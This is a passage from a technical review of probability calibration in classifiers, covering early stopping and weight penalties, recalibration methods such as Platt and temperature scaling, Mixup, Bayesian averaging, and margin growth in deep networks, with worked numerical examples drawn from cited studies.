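The proof applies the comparison lemma to the penalized weights u. At u, the slope of the training loss is −λu, because it must balance the slope of the penalty. By convexity, loss(u) − loss(w) is then at most λ(u·w − ‖u‖²). Substituting this bound into the lemma and rearranging gives the result.

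The penalized weights u lie in a ball around the stopped weights w whose radius is 0.707 times the length of w. The angle between u and w is therefore at most 45 degrees, and w is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as u. These bounds hold at every stopping time and for every convex loss whose slope changes at a limited rate.

This range allows widely different probabilities. If the two weight vectors point the same way and early stopping gives an input a probability of 0.9, the penalized classifier could give it anything from 0.66 to 0.98. The one-weight example is less extreme. At t = 10.2, the matching penalty of 0.098 gives a weight of 1.65 and a probability of 0.84. A penalty of 0.0455 would give exactly 0.9.

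*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparison inequality to show that stopped weights nearly minimize a penalized loss. The stopped weights' penalized loss is at most the minimum for a penalty four times as strong. In experiments that included logistic regression, with both more and fewer features than examples, early stopping and weight penalties gave similar weights and similar losses on new labels.

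On separable data, the penalized weights grow without limit as λ shrinks and turn towards the maximum-margin direction, as the unpenalized weights do when the training time t grows. The distance between the two weight vectors also tends to zero, if λ is chosen to suit each t, when every training input is a weighted sum of support vectors, the training points that determine the maximum-margin direction. In that case, the parts of the two vectors perpendicular to this direction tend to the same finite limit, and a suitable λ makes the parts along it equal. The condition is common in high dimensions, where every training point is often a support vector.

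If the condition fails, the two paths can diverge. Wu and colleagues give an example with two training inputs, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), both labelled 1, with γ₂ smaller than γ. The inputs are equally close to the limiting boundary, but only the first determines its direction. For any choice of penalty at each t, the distance between the two weight vectors grows at least in proportion to ln ln ‖w‖. This bound grows extremely slowly (ln ln 1,000 is about 1.9). By the time the paths are far apart, both classifiers give most inputs probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the difference hardly matters for calibration.

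It is less clear which method is better when both are tuned optimally. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reports that in linear regression, the best penalty can come close to the lowest achievable error, while the best stopping time can do so only in degenerate cases. It also cites an earlier result that, for certain signals, a well-chosen stopping time has at most 1.69 times the error of a penalty. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) instead concludes that implicit regularization, the kind that training itself provides, dominates explicit penalties. None of these results concerns probabilities from log loss.

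### A direct bound on calibration error

The results so far bound calibration error through the log loss. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) bounds the smooth calibration error directly. It builds on the local-optimality theorem of Błasiok and colleagues, but replaces the population loss with the loss on a training set, and the abstract complexity score with an ordinary penalty on squared length.

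Their clearest result for log loss is for kernel logistic regression with a single feature. This method computes the logit as a constant plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. If the similarities are at most 1 and training reaches the minimum of the penalized loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

smooth calibration error ≤ √λ + 30/√(nλ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

A stronger penalty raises the first term, because the classifier fits the training data less well, and lowers the second, because it limits how closely the classifier can follow noise. With the best λ, the first two terms add up to 0.35 for a million examples and 0.11 for 100 million. For 1,000 examples they add up to more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Fujisawa and Futami also prove a weaker bound for several features.

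Their experiments on simulated data with one feature showed the same trade-off. As λ increased, the calibration error first fell and then rose. But with an extremely strong penalty, the error of kernel logistic regression fell towards zero again, because the classifier predicted the base rate for every input. Choosing the penalty by calibration error alone could therefore select a classifier that ignores its inputs. Choosing it by log loss would avoid this.

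### Choosing the stopping time or penalty from data

Developers usually save the weights at intervals during training and keep the ones with the lowest loss on held-out data. When the goal is accurate probabilities, that loss should be the log loss. The error rate can be useless for choosing when to stop. In the one-weight example, it is the same at every stopping time. Berta and colleagues instead stop at the lowest refinement error and correct the calibration afterwards.

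The penalty strength λ also has to be tuned on held-out examples, which are then worth including in the final fit. *RAPTOR* chooses λ on validation data, then refits the classifier on the training and validation data together, multiplying λ by the training set's share of the total. With 800 training and 200 validation examples, the final penalty is 0.8λ.

Paik and colleagues give a formula for choosing the penalty without held-out data. It uses the training inputs, the desired confidence level and a guess b at the length of the best weights. With this penalty, the excess log loss relative to the best weights of length b or less is at most of order b√(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Early stopping achieves the same rate. The result does not assume a logistic model, but it covers only new labels at the training inputs, not new inputs. The bound is also loose. For the sizes in Wu and colleagues'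 simulation and the correct guess b = 10, it is at least 0.4, while predicting 0.5 for every input gives an excess of only about 0.13.

Researchers have also proposed stopping rules computed from the training data, including one in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026). But Buna and colleagues point out that theorists understand such rules best for regression, where training and testing use the same loss. Extending their theoretical guarantees to noisy classification is harder, partly because training minimizes log loss while the goal is often a low error rate.

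### Shallow neural networks

An earlier result, from *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021), requires no knowledge of the true model. It covers neural networks with one layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Training changes only these input weights, which start out random. The inputs must be bounded, but η(x) can be any function.

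Ji and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples, the number of units and the training time grow together, the log loss of an early-stopped network approaches the lowest value any function can reach. Its probabilities therefore approach η(x), and its error rate approaches the Bayes error. The proof again relies mainly on a comparison inequality. The training loss of a network is not convex in its weights, but a very wide network is almost linear in them as long as they stay close to their starting values, and stopping early keeps them there.

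The number of training steps can depend on the sample size n alone. One valid schedule trains for about √n/8 steps and keeps the weights with the lowest training loss. However, ignoring constants, the proof requires about 100 million units for an excess log loss of 0.1 if the developer knows how far the weights should move from their starting values, and about 20 trillion otherwise. The bounds are smaller for easier problems, where a simple reference model approximates η(x) well.

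Ji and colleagues prove that, with a single feature, a large class of interpolating rules cannot reach the Bayes error, but they do not show that neural networks need early stopping. The class contains every rule that, between two neighbouring training points with the same label, always predicts that label. If η(x) = 0.9 everywhere, both neighbours have label 0 in about 1% of the gaps, and predicting 0 there raises the error rate by about 0.008 however large the sample is. This limit does not apply to the weighted-neighbour rule of Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, because it also averages over points further away and can predict 1 between two 0s.

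### Flipped labels: optimal decisions, wrong probabilities

Early stopping can also give the best possible decisions when the logistic model is wrong, but the probabilities may then stay wrong. In the model of Buna and colleagues, the two equally common clusters have centres μ and −μ and the same normal spread, and an example's label matches its cluster except with probability p. The flips don't move the best boundary, whose weights w\* follow from the centres and the spread. But they do change the true probabilities to

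η(x) = p + (1 − 2p) × σ(2w\*·x).

If p = 0.1, η(x) always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A sigmoid of a linear score takes every value between 0 and 1, so no weights can reproduce η(x). The weights with the lowest population log loss still have the right direction and equal w\* times a number between 0 and 2.

Their stopping rule requires only the length of w\*. Training stops once the weights w are at least four times that long, which always happens on separable data. The comparison lemma shows that while the training loss is above that of the best linear weights, w is at most twice as long as those weights, and so at most four times as long as w\*. The loss must therefore have fallen to that of the best linear weights by the time training stops.

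The excess error rate of the stopped classifier then depends on how quickly the variances of the features decrease. For any cutoff h, it is at most of order

(effective number of directions)/n + h,

up to small terms, where a direction with variance v counts as v/(v + h). Lowering h shrinks the second term but includes more directions in the first. If the variance in direction i is proportional to i^(−2a) for some a above ½, the best cutoff gives a rate of n^(−2a/(2a+1)). If the variance falls exponentially, the rate is (ln n)/n.

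Buna and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which shows that every method, linear or not, has an excess error rate of at least the same order for some pair of cluster centres. Early stopping is therefore minimax-optimal for these variances, meaning that no method can improve on its worst-case excess error rate by more than a constant factor. In simulations with a range of sample sizes, the errors of the stopped classifier and of the best classifier along the same training path, picked with hindsight, both fell at nearly the predicted rates.

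Classifiers that separate the training data do much worse. Buna and colleagues prove that when the number of features d is much larger than the number of examples n, every such classifier has an excess error rate of at least order n/d. With about n ln n features, this lower bound is of order 1/ln n. Unlike the corresponding theorem by Wu and colleagues, this one does not require the signal to lie in a few directions. Ignoring constants, for a million examples and variances of 1/i², n^(−2/3) is 0.0001 and 1/ln n is 0.07.

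The fast rates for decisions come from a new way of converting a bound on log loss into a bound on error rate. The usual inequality bounds the excess error by the square root of the excess log loss, so an excess log loss of order n^(−2/3) would guarantee only an excess error of order n^(−1/3). Buna and colleagues show that, near the best linear weights, the excess error is at most proportional to the excess log loss. But they measure excess log loss against the best linear classifier rather than η(x), so their guarantee covers the error rate but not the reported probabilities.

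If each cluster centre is two standard deviations from the boundary and p = 0.1, the best linear classifier has an ECE of about 0.07. At one standard deviation from the boundary, it gives the more likely label a probability of 0.73, although the true probability is 0.89. At four standard deviations, it gives 0.98 instead of 0.90. The stopped classifier approaches the same probabilities as the sample grows, so neither more data nor a better stopping time would bring its ECE to zero.

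## Correcting probabilities after training

A developer can also correct a trained classifier's probabilities without changing its weights. In this method, called recalibration, the developer uses labelled examples held out from training to fit a function that converts the classifier's scores into better probabilities. For a linear classifier, recalibration can correct for a weight vector of the wrong length, but not for one that points in the wrong direction.

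### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced for SVMs in 1999, turns a trained classifier's score s into the probability σ(As + B). The developer picks the A and B that give the lowest log loss on held-out examples. This amounts to logistic regression with the score as its only feature.

Temperature scaling drops B and fits a single number, the temperature T, so the probability becomes σ(s/T). A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards one half, and a temperature below 1 moves it towards 0 or 1. With more than two classes, T divides each class's logit. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the method back to David Cox, who used the multiplier 1/T in 1958 to test whether forecasts were calibrated. This multiplier is the calibration slope from earlier sections.

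Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function of the score that has the lowest loss on the held-out examples, without assuming a formula for that function. The algorithm sorts the examples by score and starts with each label as its own prediction. Whenever a prediction is higher than the next one, it merges the two groups and predicts their average label. If the sorted labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third are out of order, so both get 0.5 and the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The first and last predictions are exactly 0 and 1, which shows how isotonic regression can be overconfident when data are scarce.

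| Method | Corrected probability | What it fits | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(s/T) | one number | never change |
| Platt scaling | σ(As + B) | two numbers | can change |
| Isotonic regression | non-decreasing step function of s | position and height of each step | can change |

All three methods use only the score, so two inputs with the same score get the same corrected probability. Recalibration therefore cannot reduce the grouping loss. It also cannot reverse the order of two inputs as long as A is positive.

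Temperature scaling cannot move a probability from one side of one half to the other. This is usually useful, because it leaves the error rate unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among corrections that are linear in the logits, only temperature scaling always keeps the predicted class. But it also means that temperature scaling cannot fully correct a probability that is on the wrong side of one half. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examined how confident language models said they were in their answers. For Gemma3-1B on one set of questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.262, because the stated confidence was far above one half and most of the answers were wrong. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

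The same study illustrates a drawback of isotonic regression, which merged the models' average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3. Platt scaling kept them all.

Flexible methods do better when the sigmoid has the wrong shape. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) argues that the best correction is often far from a sigmoid, and that a large data set makes it possible to learn the right shape. But held-out sets are often small. *CalArena* compared dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 pairs of model and data set. Smooth functions did better than methods that sort predictions into bins, and general-purpose tree models such as XGBoost did poorly. The benchmark ranks methods by how much they improve a proper loss, because ECE alone would not penalize a correction that merges inputs with different true probabilities.

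### Why the correction needs held-out data

After training to t = 1,000, the one-weight classifier has a weight of 6.9 and reports a probability of 0.999 where the true probability is 0.9. Its decision disagrees with the label on about 100 of 1,000 held-out examples. The log loss on all 1,000 is lowest at a temperature of T = 3.1, which brings the reported probability back to 0.9.

The classifier makes no mistakes on its ten training examples. Its log loss on them at temperature T is ln(1 + e^(−6.9/T)), which keeps falling as T approaches zero. Fitting the temperature to the training set would therefore make the classifier even more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro prove in general that there is a single best temperature if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the examples used for fitting, and that otherwise the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero.

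The other methods also fail when fitted to training data that the classifier separates. Sorting these examples by score puts all the 0s before all the 1s, so isotonic regression, for example, outputs only 0 and 1. Its expected calibration error on new data then equals its error rate.

To guard against such extremes, Platt adjusted the labels. If the fitting set has n₁ examples with label 1 and n₀ with label 0, his method replaces the label 1 with (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 2) and the label 0 with 1/(n₀ + 2). This keeps A finite, but it hardly helps on an interpolated training set. With 500 examples of each label, all with a signed score of exactly 1, the fitted probabilities are 0.998 and 0.002, no matter how much noise there is in the population.

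If a logistic regression cannot separate its training set, its calibration slope on that set is already 1, so fitting a temperature to that set changes nothing.

A classifier can also make no mistakes on held-out data if the held-out set is too small. A classifier with an error rate of 1% gets all 100 of 100 held-out examples right 37% of the time, and the best temperature T is then zero again. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above, or adding a small penalty to the fit.

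Holding out data to fit the sigmoid leaves less for training the classifier. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana describe a method, also used by Platt, that avoids this by splitting the data into three parts. Each of three classifiers trains on two parts and scores the third, so every part is scored by a classifier that did not train on it. The pooled scores are enough to fit the sigmoid, and the final classifier can train on all the data.

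### Correcting the score with the angle

For normally distributed inputs, the length-and-angle formula gives the share of label 1 at each score, so the correction could be computed instead of fitted. Li and Sur build a predictor that uses this share as the corrected probability. They set the length of the true weights to 1 and include the strength of the signal in the link function g. The larger the angle between the learned and the true weights, the more the predictor shrinks the score. It gives the true probabilities when the learned direction is exactly right, and the base rate for every input when the learned direction is perpendicular to the true one.

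The predictor is calibrated because its output at each score is the share of label 1 among inputs with that score. For the same reason, no other function of the score comes closer to the true probabilities. This is true whether closeness is measured by squared error, Kullback–Leibler divergence or any other loss in the Bregman family, because under these losses the best single prediction for a group is the group's average.

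In practice, the angle is unknown. Li and Sur estimate its size from the training data, using earlier results on penalized classifiers with many features. They use held-out labels only to check whether the learned weights point towards the true ones or away from them. In their simulation, checking with 100 held-out examples gave the wrong answer in 0.89% of 5,000 trials. They prove that, with the estimated angle, the calibration error at every level tends to zero as the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. But the method needs the link function, including the strength of the signal, and the covariance of the features. Unlabelled data can supply the covariance, but the link function is harder to obtain.

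Platt scaling needs neither, and with enough held-out data it can reach the same predictor. Suppose the link is g(s) = Φ(as + b), and Platt scaling uses g in place of the sigmoid. Averaging Φ over normal noise again gives a Φ. If the learned weights have length L and are at an angle θ to the true ones, the angle-based predictor therefore has the form g(A\*s + B\*), with

A\* = cos θ / (L √(1 + a² sin² θ)) and B\* = (b/a) × (1/√(1 + a² sin² θ) − 1).

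Li and Sur prove that the fitted A and B converge to these values as the held-out set grows. In the earlier probit example, the right multiplier for a learned length of 5 is 0.127, which lowers the ECE from 0.257 to zero.

The sigmoid is close enough to a probit curve for the result to hold approximately. Li and Sur simulated 1,000 examples with 2,000 correlated normal features and a sigmoid link, and trained a logistic regression with a weight penalty. The offset B\* implies an angle of about 60 degrees between the learned and true weights. The uncorrected probabilities were poor, while the angle-based ones were well calibrated. Platt scaling failed with 100 held-out examples but worked with 20,000, giving A = 0.340 and B = −0.152. The formulas predict 0.299 and −0.160.

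On the six data sets with real inputs and simulated labels, Platt scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.141 to 0.061 with 100 held-out examples and to 0.037 with 500. Isotonic regression lowered it to 0.075 and 0.056, respectively. The angle-based predictor averaged 0.023, but it used the true angle, so that figure is a target for the other methods rather than a result a developer could expect.

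### When no temperature is good enough

In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) reach a much more pessimistic result for classifiers that interpolate data with many classes, some of which overlap.

In the simplest example, k classes lie on a line in pairs. Each class is spread evenly over an interval of length 1. The two intervals of a pair overlap, and different pairs are far apart. An input in an overlap belongs to each class of its pair with probability one half, and never to any of the other k − 2 classes.

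The result covers every classifier that meets two conditions:

- At each training input, the logit of the labelled class is more than ln k above all the others, and the other logits differ from one another by at most a constant.
- Around a fixed share of the training inputs in each overlap, the logit of the labelled class stays nearly the same within a small distance. The distance is large enough for these neighbourhoods to cover a fixed share of the overlap.

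When a new input falls in such a neighbourhood, close to a training input from the left-hand class of a pair, the classifier strongly favours that class. The right-hand class is just as likely, but the classifier gives it about the same logit as the impossible classes. Because these logits are so similar, a temperature can raise the right-hand class's probability only by raising the probabilities of the impossible classes too.

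A short calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose that all the logits except the highest are equal, and that the highest exceeds them by G. With r = e^(G/T), the favoured class gets the probability r/(r + k − 1) and every other class gets 1/(r + k − 1). Half of the labels belong to the favoured class and half to the other class of the pair, so the average log loss is

ln(r + k − 1) − ½ ln r.

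The loss is lowest when r = k − 1, where it equals ln 2 + ½ ln(k − 1). The true probabilities have a loss of ln 2, so the excess is ½ ln(k − 1). With 1,000 classes, the best temperature gives 0.5 to the favoured class and 0.0005 to the other class in the overlap, and the excess loss is 3.45. A temperature chosen in practice would do worse, since it must also fit the inputs outside the overlaps.

Chidambaram and Ge prove that the excess loss is at least of order (1 − α − 1/k) ln k, where 1 − α is the length of the overlap. This holds even if the developer knows the true probabilities when choosing the temperature. A uniform guess over all classes also has an excess loss of order ln k, so by this measure the corrected classifier is no better than guessing when there are many classes. Chidambaram and Ge extend the result to inputs with any number of features.

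Chidambaram and Ge trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that, on the training images, the highest logit averaged 14.6 and the next highest 0.4. The gap barely changed when they moved away from a training image by up to about the distance to the nearest image of another class. This supports the assumption that the gaps are large and stable, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining logits are nearly equal. A network that has learned that cats resemble dogs may give "dog" a much higher logit than "lorry" for a picture labelled "cat", and adjusting the temperature could then recover a reasonable probability for "dog".

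### Mixup and the label-noise experiments

Mixup instead changes the training itself, by training the classifier on weighted averages of two inputs, with their labels averaged using the same weights. For example, a point 30% of the way from a cat image to a dog image is labeled 70% cat and 30% dog.

Mixup constrains the predictions between training inputs, which ordinary training leaves unconstrained. Any point in an overlap lies between many pairs of training inputs from both classes, so a classifier that minimizes the Mixup loss has to give both classes a substantial probability. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the classifier's excess loss stays below a constant that depends on neither the number of classes nor the size of the overlap, provided that its predictions aren't too extreme in the few places that no mixture reaches. With d features, lines between pairs cover almost none of the space,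 so in the general proof they mix d + 1 inputs at a time. The constant bound rules out the worst failures, but it isn't zero, so it doesn't guarantee calibration.

The experiments compared Mixup alone with ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. One dataset had two normally distributed clusters, with 300 features and 4,000 training examples. The others were photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). To make the image classes overlap, they were paired up, and a share of each class's training images was given the partner's label. The table also lists the loss of a uniform guess and, for the clusters, the Bayes error calculated from the distance between them.

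| Data | Uniform guess | Ordinary training, temperature scaled | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, Bayes error 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Clusters, Bayes error 0.33 | 0.69 | 3.73 | 0.75 |
| Clusters, Bayes error 0.47 | 0.69 | 4.30 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, no flips | 2.30 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% flips | 2.30 | 5.95 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-100, no flips | 4.61 | 5.50 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% flips | 4.61 | 8.02 | 3.54 |
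| SVHN, no flips | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| SVHN, 50% flips | 2.30 | 4.18 | 1.50 |

Mixup had a lower log loss than temperature scaling every time, and the difference grew with the overlap. Mixup usually had a lower ECE too. For CIFAR-10 with 50% flips, ECE was 0.18 with Mixup and 0.55 after temperature scaling, though on SVHN without flips temperature scaling did slightly better, at 0.07 against 0.09.

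However, temperature scaling can work better than these numbers suggest. A very high temperature makes every prediction nearly uniform, so the loss at the best temperature should never be much higher than that of a uniform guess. Several losses in the table are far higher, so the fitted temperatures were far from the best ones. In all nine image experiments, temperature scaling lowered the loss by about 9%, roughly what a temperature of 1.1 would do if almost all the loss came from confident mistakes. The fitting procedure is a likely cause, since Berta and colleagues found that the optimizer in common implementations sometimes stops at a poor temperature.

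The experiments show how overconfident networks become when they interpolate overlapping classes without other safeguards, but they are weaker evidence that no temperature could have helped. Even with mixup, the loss on the clusters with the most overlap was higher than that of a uniform guess, and mixing five inputs at a time only reduced it to 0.74.

### How both results can be true

Li and Sur find that rescaling the score is enough to correct the probabilities, while Chidambaram and Ge find that rescaling fails. The two papers differ in their assumptions about the classes and scores, and in their standards for success.

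With two classes, the calculation above gives an excess loss of ½ ln 1 = 0. There are no impossible classes to take probability from the plausible one, so a high temperature can bring both probabilities to one half. The failure requires many classes and a network whose outputs do not distinguish the plausible alternative from the rest. Li and Sur study two classes with a single score, and their normally distributed inputs ensure that the true probability rises smoothly with the score on average.

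Li and Sur prove that their predictor is calibrated and that no other function of the score comes closer to the true probabilities. The best function of a poor score can still be far from the true probabilities, and Chidambaram and Ge measure the whole distance between the predicted and true probabilities. In the example with 1,000 classes, the best temperature gives the favoured class a probability of 0.5, and that class is correct half the time, so the confidence in the top class is calibrated even though the probabilities of the other classes are badly wrong.

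The same can happen with two classes. Suppose the two classes occupy overlapping intervals, with half of all inputs in the overlap, and a classifier copies the nearest training label with the same confidence everywhere. It is always right outside the overlap and right half the time inside it. Temperature scaling sets its confidence to 0.75, which is perfectly calibrated. But the true probability of the chosen label is 1 for half the inputs and 0.5 for the rest, so every prediction is off by 0.25 and the probability error is 0.0625. No function of this classifier's score could reduce that error, because the score is the same inside and outside the overlap.

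### Refine first, then calibrate

Berta and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that training should focus on reducing refinement error, because recalibration can remove calibration error but not refinement error. Developers usually choose the weights with the lowest validation loss, which is the sum of both errors. If the two errors reach their minima at different times during training, this choice is a compromise that minimizes neither.

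Suppose the validation loss after 50 passes over the data is 0.32, of which 0.02 is calibration error and 0.30 is refinement error. After 100 passes it is 0.37, of which 0.10 is calibration error and 0.27 is refinement error. The usual rule of choosing the weights with the lowest validation loss would keep the earlier ones. But with perfect recalibration, the later weights would have a loss of 0.27 and the earlier ones 0.30.

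In deep learning, a network often keeps getting better at telling the classes apart while its growing scores make its calibration worse. Berta and colleagues therefore fit a temperature to the validation set after every pass through the training data, and keep the weights with the lowest loss after this correction. To make this practical, they find the temperature by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the best value.

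Rescaling the log-odds by a single factor removes all the calibration error in a model with two equally common normal clusters, one for each label, with the same spread and with centres on opposite sides of the origin. Along any learned direction, the inputs of each label again form a normal cluster. If the two centres are a standard deviations apart along that direction, the share of inputs at position z with label 1 is σ(az), where σ is the logistic function and z is measured in standard deviations from the origin. The true log-odds given z are therefore az. The classifier reports Lz, where L is proportional to the length of its weight vector, so dividing by a temperature of L/a calibrates it. Its error rate is Φ(−a/2) for any positive L. With a = 2 and L = 6, the error rate is 16% and the right temperature is 3. If the clusters are unbalanced or off-centre, the correction also needs an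 offset, as in Platt scaling.

For logistic regression on clustered data, in the limit of many examples and features, either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first as the weight penalty weakens. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error tends to be lowest at a stronger penalty, which corresponds to stopping training earlier. When only a few features are informative, refinement error often reaches its minimum first. In these calculations, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then rescaling lowered the log loss by up to 25% compared with choosing the penalty by log loss.

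Their experiments with real data support the same conclusion. They trained two kinds of image network ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Temperature scaling improved the log loss of the weights chosen in the usual way, and choosing the weights by their loss after this correction improved it further. They also trained XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular data sets. The method helped on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results for smaller ones were noisy. The method is less reliable with a small validation set, because it uses the same examples for stopping, tuning and recalibration.

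### Averaging over plausible weights

The methods so far correct the output of a single set of weights. A Bayesian classifier instead averages the predictions of all possible weights. The Bayes-optimal predictor does the same using the real distribution of the true weights, but that distribution is usually unknown, so a Bayesian classifier starts from an assumed one, called the prior. When plausible weights disagree about an input, the averaged probability is moderate.

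In the one-weight example, suppose the prior makes every value of σ(w) between 0 and 1 equally likely. If all n training examples agree, the averaged probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 0.75 after two examples, 0.917 after ten and 0.990 after a hundred. With gradient descent, the probability would approach 1 in all three cases. Platt's adjusted labels come from the same calculation.

With many features, averaging over the plausible weights changes the probabilities of some inputs more than others. For a probit link, if an input's score has mean m and standard deviation v across the plausible weights, its averaged probability is Φ(m/√(1 + v²)). For example, two inputs with a mean score of 3 would both get a probability of 0.999 from a single set of weights that gave them that score. After averaging, an input that resembles the training data and has v = 0.5 gets 0.996, while an unusual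 input with v = 4 gets 0.77. Temperature scaling would give both inputs the same probability because they have the same score. Averaging can therefore reduce refinement error as well as calibration error.

Computing the average is slow for a classifier with thousands of weights, because it requires sampling from a complicated distribution in thousands of dimensions. The Laplace approximation takes less computation. It trains the classifier with a weight penalty in the usual way, then treats the plausible weights as normally distributed around the result. The curvature of the training loss determines the spread. Where the loss rises steeply, the spread is small because the data constrain the weights tightly. The approximation leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged but always makes them less confident.

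Both methods also need a prior, which the weight penalty provides. Empirical Bayes chooses the penalty strength that gives the training labels the highest probability when averaged over all weights, so it needs no held-out data.

### Which correction works best in the random-features model

The random-features study by Clarté and colleagues compares these approaches in a simplified neural network. The first layer computes features using fixed random weights, and training fits only the weights on those features. The inputs are normally distributed, and there are two training examples per input dimension. The labels are so noisy that even a classifier using the true probabilities would have an error rate of 33%. Clarté and colleagues derived the calibration error in the limit of a large network and checked it in simulations with 200 input dimensions.

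| Classifier | Calibration at a prediction of 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Penalty close to zero | overconfident at every network size, with an error of up to 0.25 |
| Penalty with the lowest error rate | overconfident |
| Penalty with the lowest log loss | better, but overconfident in small networks and underconfident in large ones |
| Laplace approximation | less confident than the classifier it starts from, which may help or hurt |
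| Empirical Bayes | error close to zero at every network size |
| Penalty with the lowest error rate, then temperature scaling | error of about 0.001 |

With almost no regularization penalty, the calibration error peaks where the network becomes just large enough to separate its training set. At that point, inputs given a predicted probability of 0.75 have a true probability of 0.5 on average, as in the linear case. Temperature scaling removes the peak, but tuning the penalty doesn't.

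The Laplace approximation was unreliable. It reduces confidence whether or not the classifier is overconfident, so it harmed the classifier whose penalty already suited the log loss. In one setting it made even the classifier with almost no penalty underconfident.

Averaging hardly changed the decisions. With the penalty that minimizes the error rate, the error rates of the averaged and single classifiers differed by about 0.00001. Empirical Bayes had the best calibration, but it made slightly more errors than the classifier tuned for decisions because its penalty was close to the best one for log loss.

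Tuning the penalty for the error rate and then applying temperature scaling gave the best combination of accuracy and calibration. It kept the lowest error rate among the practical methods and was almost as well calibrated as empirical Bayes. Its probabilities also followed those of the Bayes-optimal predictor more closely from input to input than when the penalty was tuned for log loss. This fits the advice of Berta and colleagues to choose the weights for how well they separate the classes and adjust the scale afterwards, although here the error rate was used instead of the refinement error. The method takes far less computation than sampling but needs a held-out set. The first layer's features are not learned in this model, so the ranking of methods may not hold when they are.

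## Deep networks and language models

In the linear theory, overconfidence arises when the training data are separable and the weights keep growing after the classifier has fitted every label. A deep network can meet both conditions. But developers stop training, penalize large weights and sometimes use each example only once, so real networks may stay far from the limit the theory describes. Most measurements on real networks are consistent with the theory but do not test it. A test would have to change only whether the network fits its labels or how large its logits can grow.

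### Margins in deep networks

Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier doubles its score. In a network with L layers of ReLU units and no added constants, it multiplies the score by 2^L, because each layer contributes a factor of 2. Networks with this kind of scaling are homogeneous, and Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a counterpart of the theorem of Soudry and colleagues for them. They assume that training on log loss has at some point brought the total loss over the training set below ln 2, which is possible only if the network labels every training example correctly. From then on,

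- the length of the weight vector grows like (ln t)^(1/L),
- the training loss falls towards zero slightly faster than 1/t, and
- a smoothed version of the normalized margin (the smallest signed score divided by the length to the power L) never falls.

The logits are proportional to the length of the weight vector raised to the power L, the number of layers, and they grow like ln t with training time t at any depth, as in the linear case. But in a deep network, a small change in the weights has a large effect on confidence. In a ten-layer network, making every weight 7% larger roughly doubles every logit.

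Many modern networks are not homogeneous, for instance because they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a broad class of such networks, for the exponential loss and under a stricter condition on the training loss. It also proves that the direction of the weights converges, so a new input's predicted probability approaches 0 or 1 unless its score in the limiting direction is exactly zero. The ECE therefore tends to the error rate of the limiting network.

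These theorems are weaker than the linear one. The limiting direction satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the largest margin, and for a linear classifier only the maximum-margin direction satisfies them. But the problem is not convex for a network, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) describes the conditions as local, so the limit need not have the largest possible margin. The theorems also don't determine how the network behaves between training inputs, so they don't determine how many new inputs it misclassifies.

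Ordinary training may never reach a loss low enough for the theorems to apply. With 50,000 training images, a total loss of ln 2 is an average of 0.000014 per image. The CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues still had an average loss of 0.00003 after 4,000 passes over the data. The theorems also assume training without weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights that keeps them finite.

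Lyu and Li trained small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ within 9,000 passes through the data, which requires signed scores above 1,800. The normalized margin kept rising, and longer training made the networks more robust to small changes in the images. Developers who want robust decisions therefore have a reason to keep training even as the probabilities become more extreme. The experiments support the theory's account of margins, but Lyu and Li did not measure calibration.

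### Image classifiers since 2017

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The log loss on test images dropped when they cut the step size after 250 passes, then rose for the rest of training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They give the same explanation as the linear theory, that once the network classifies almost all training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident.

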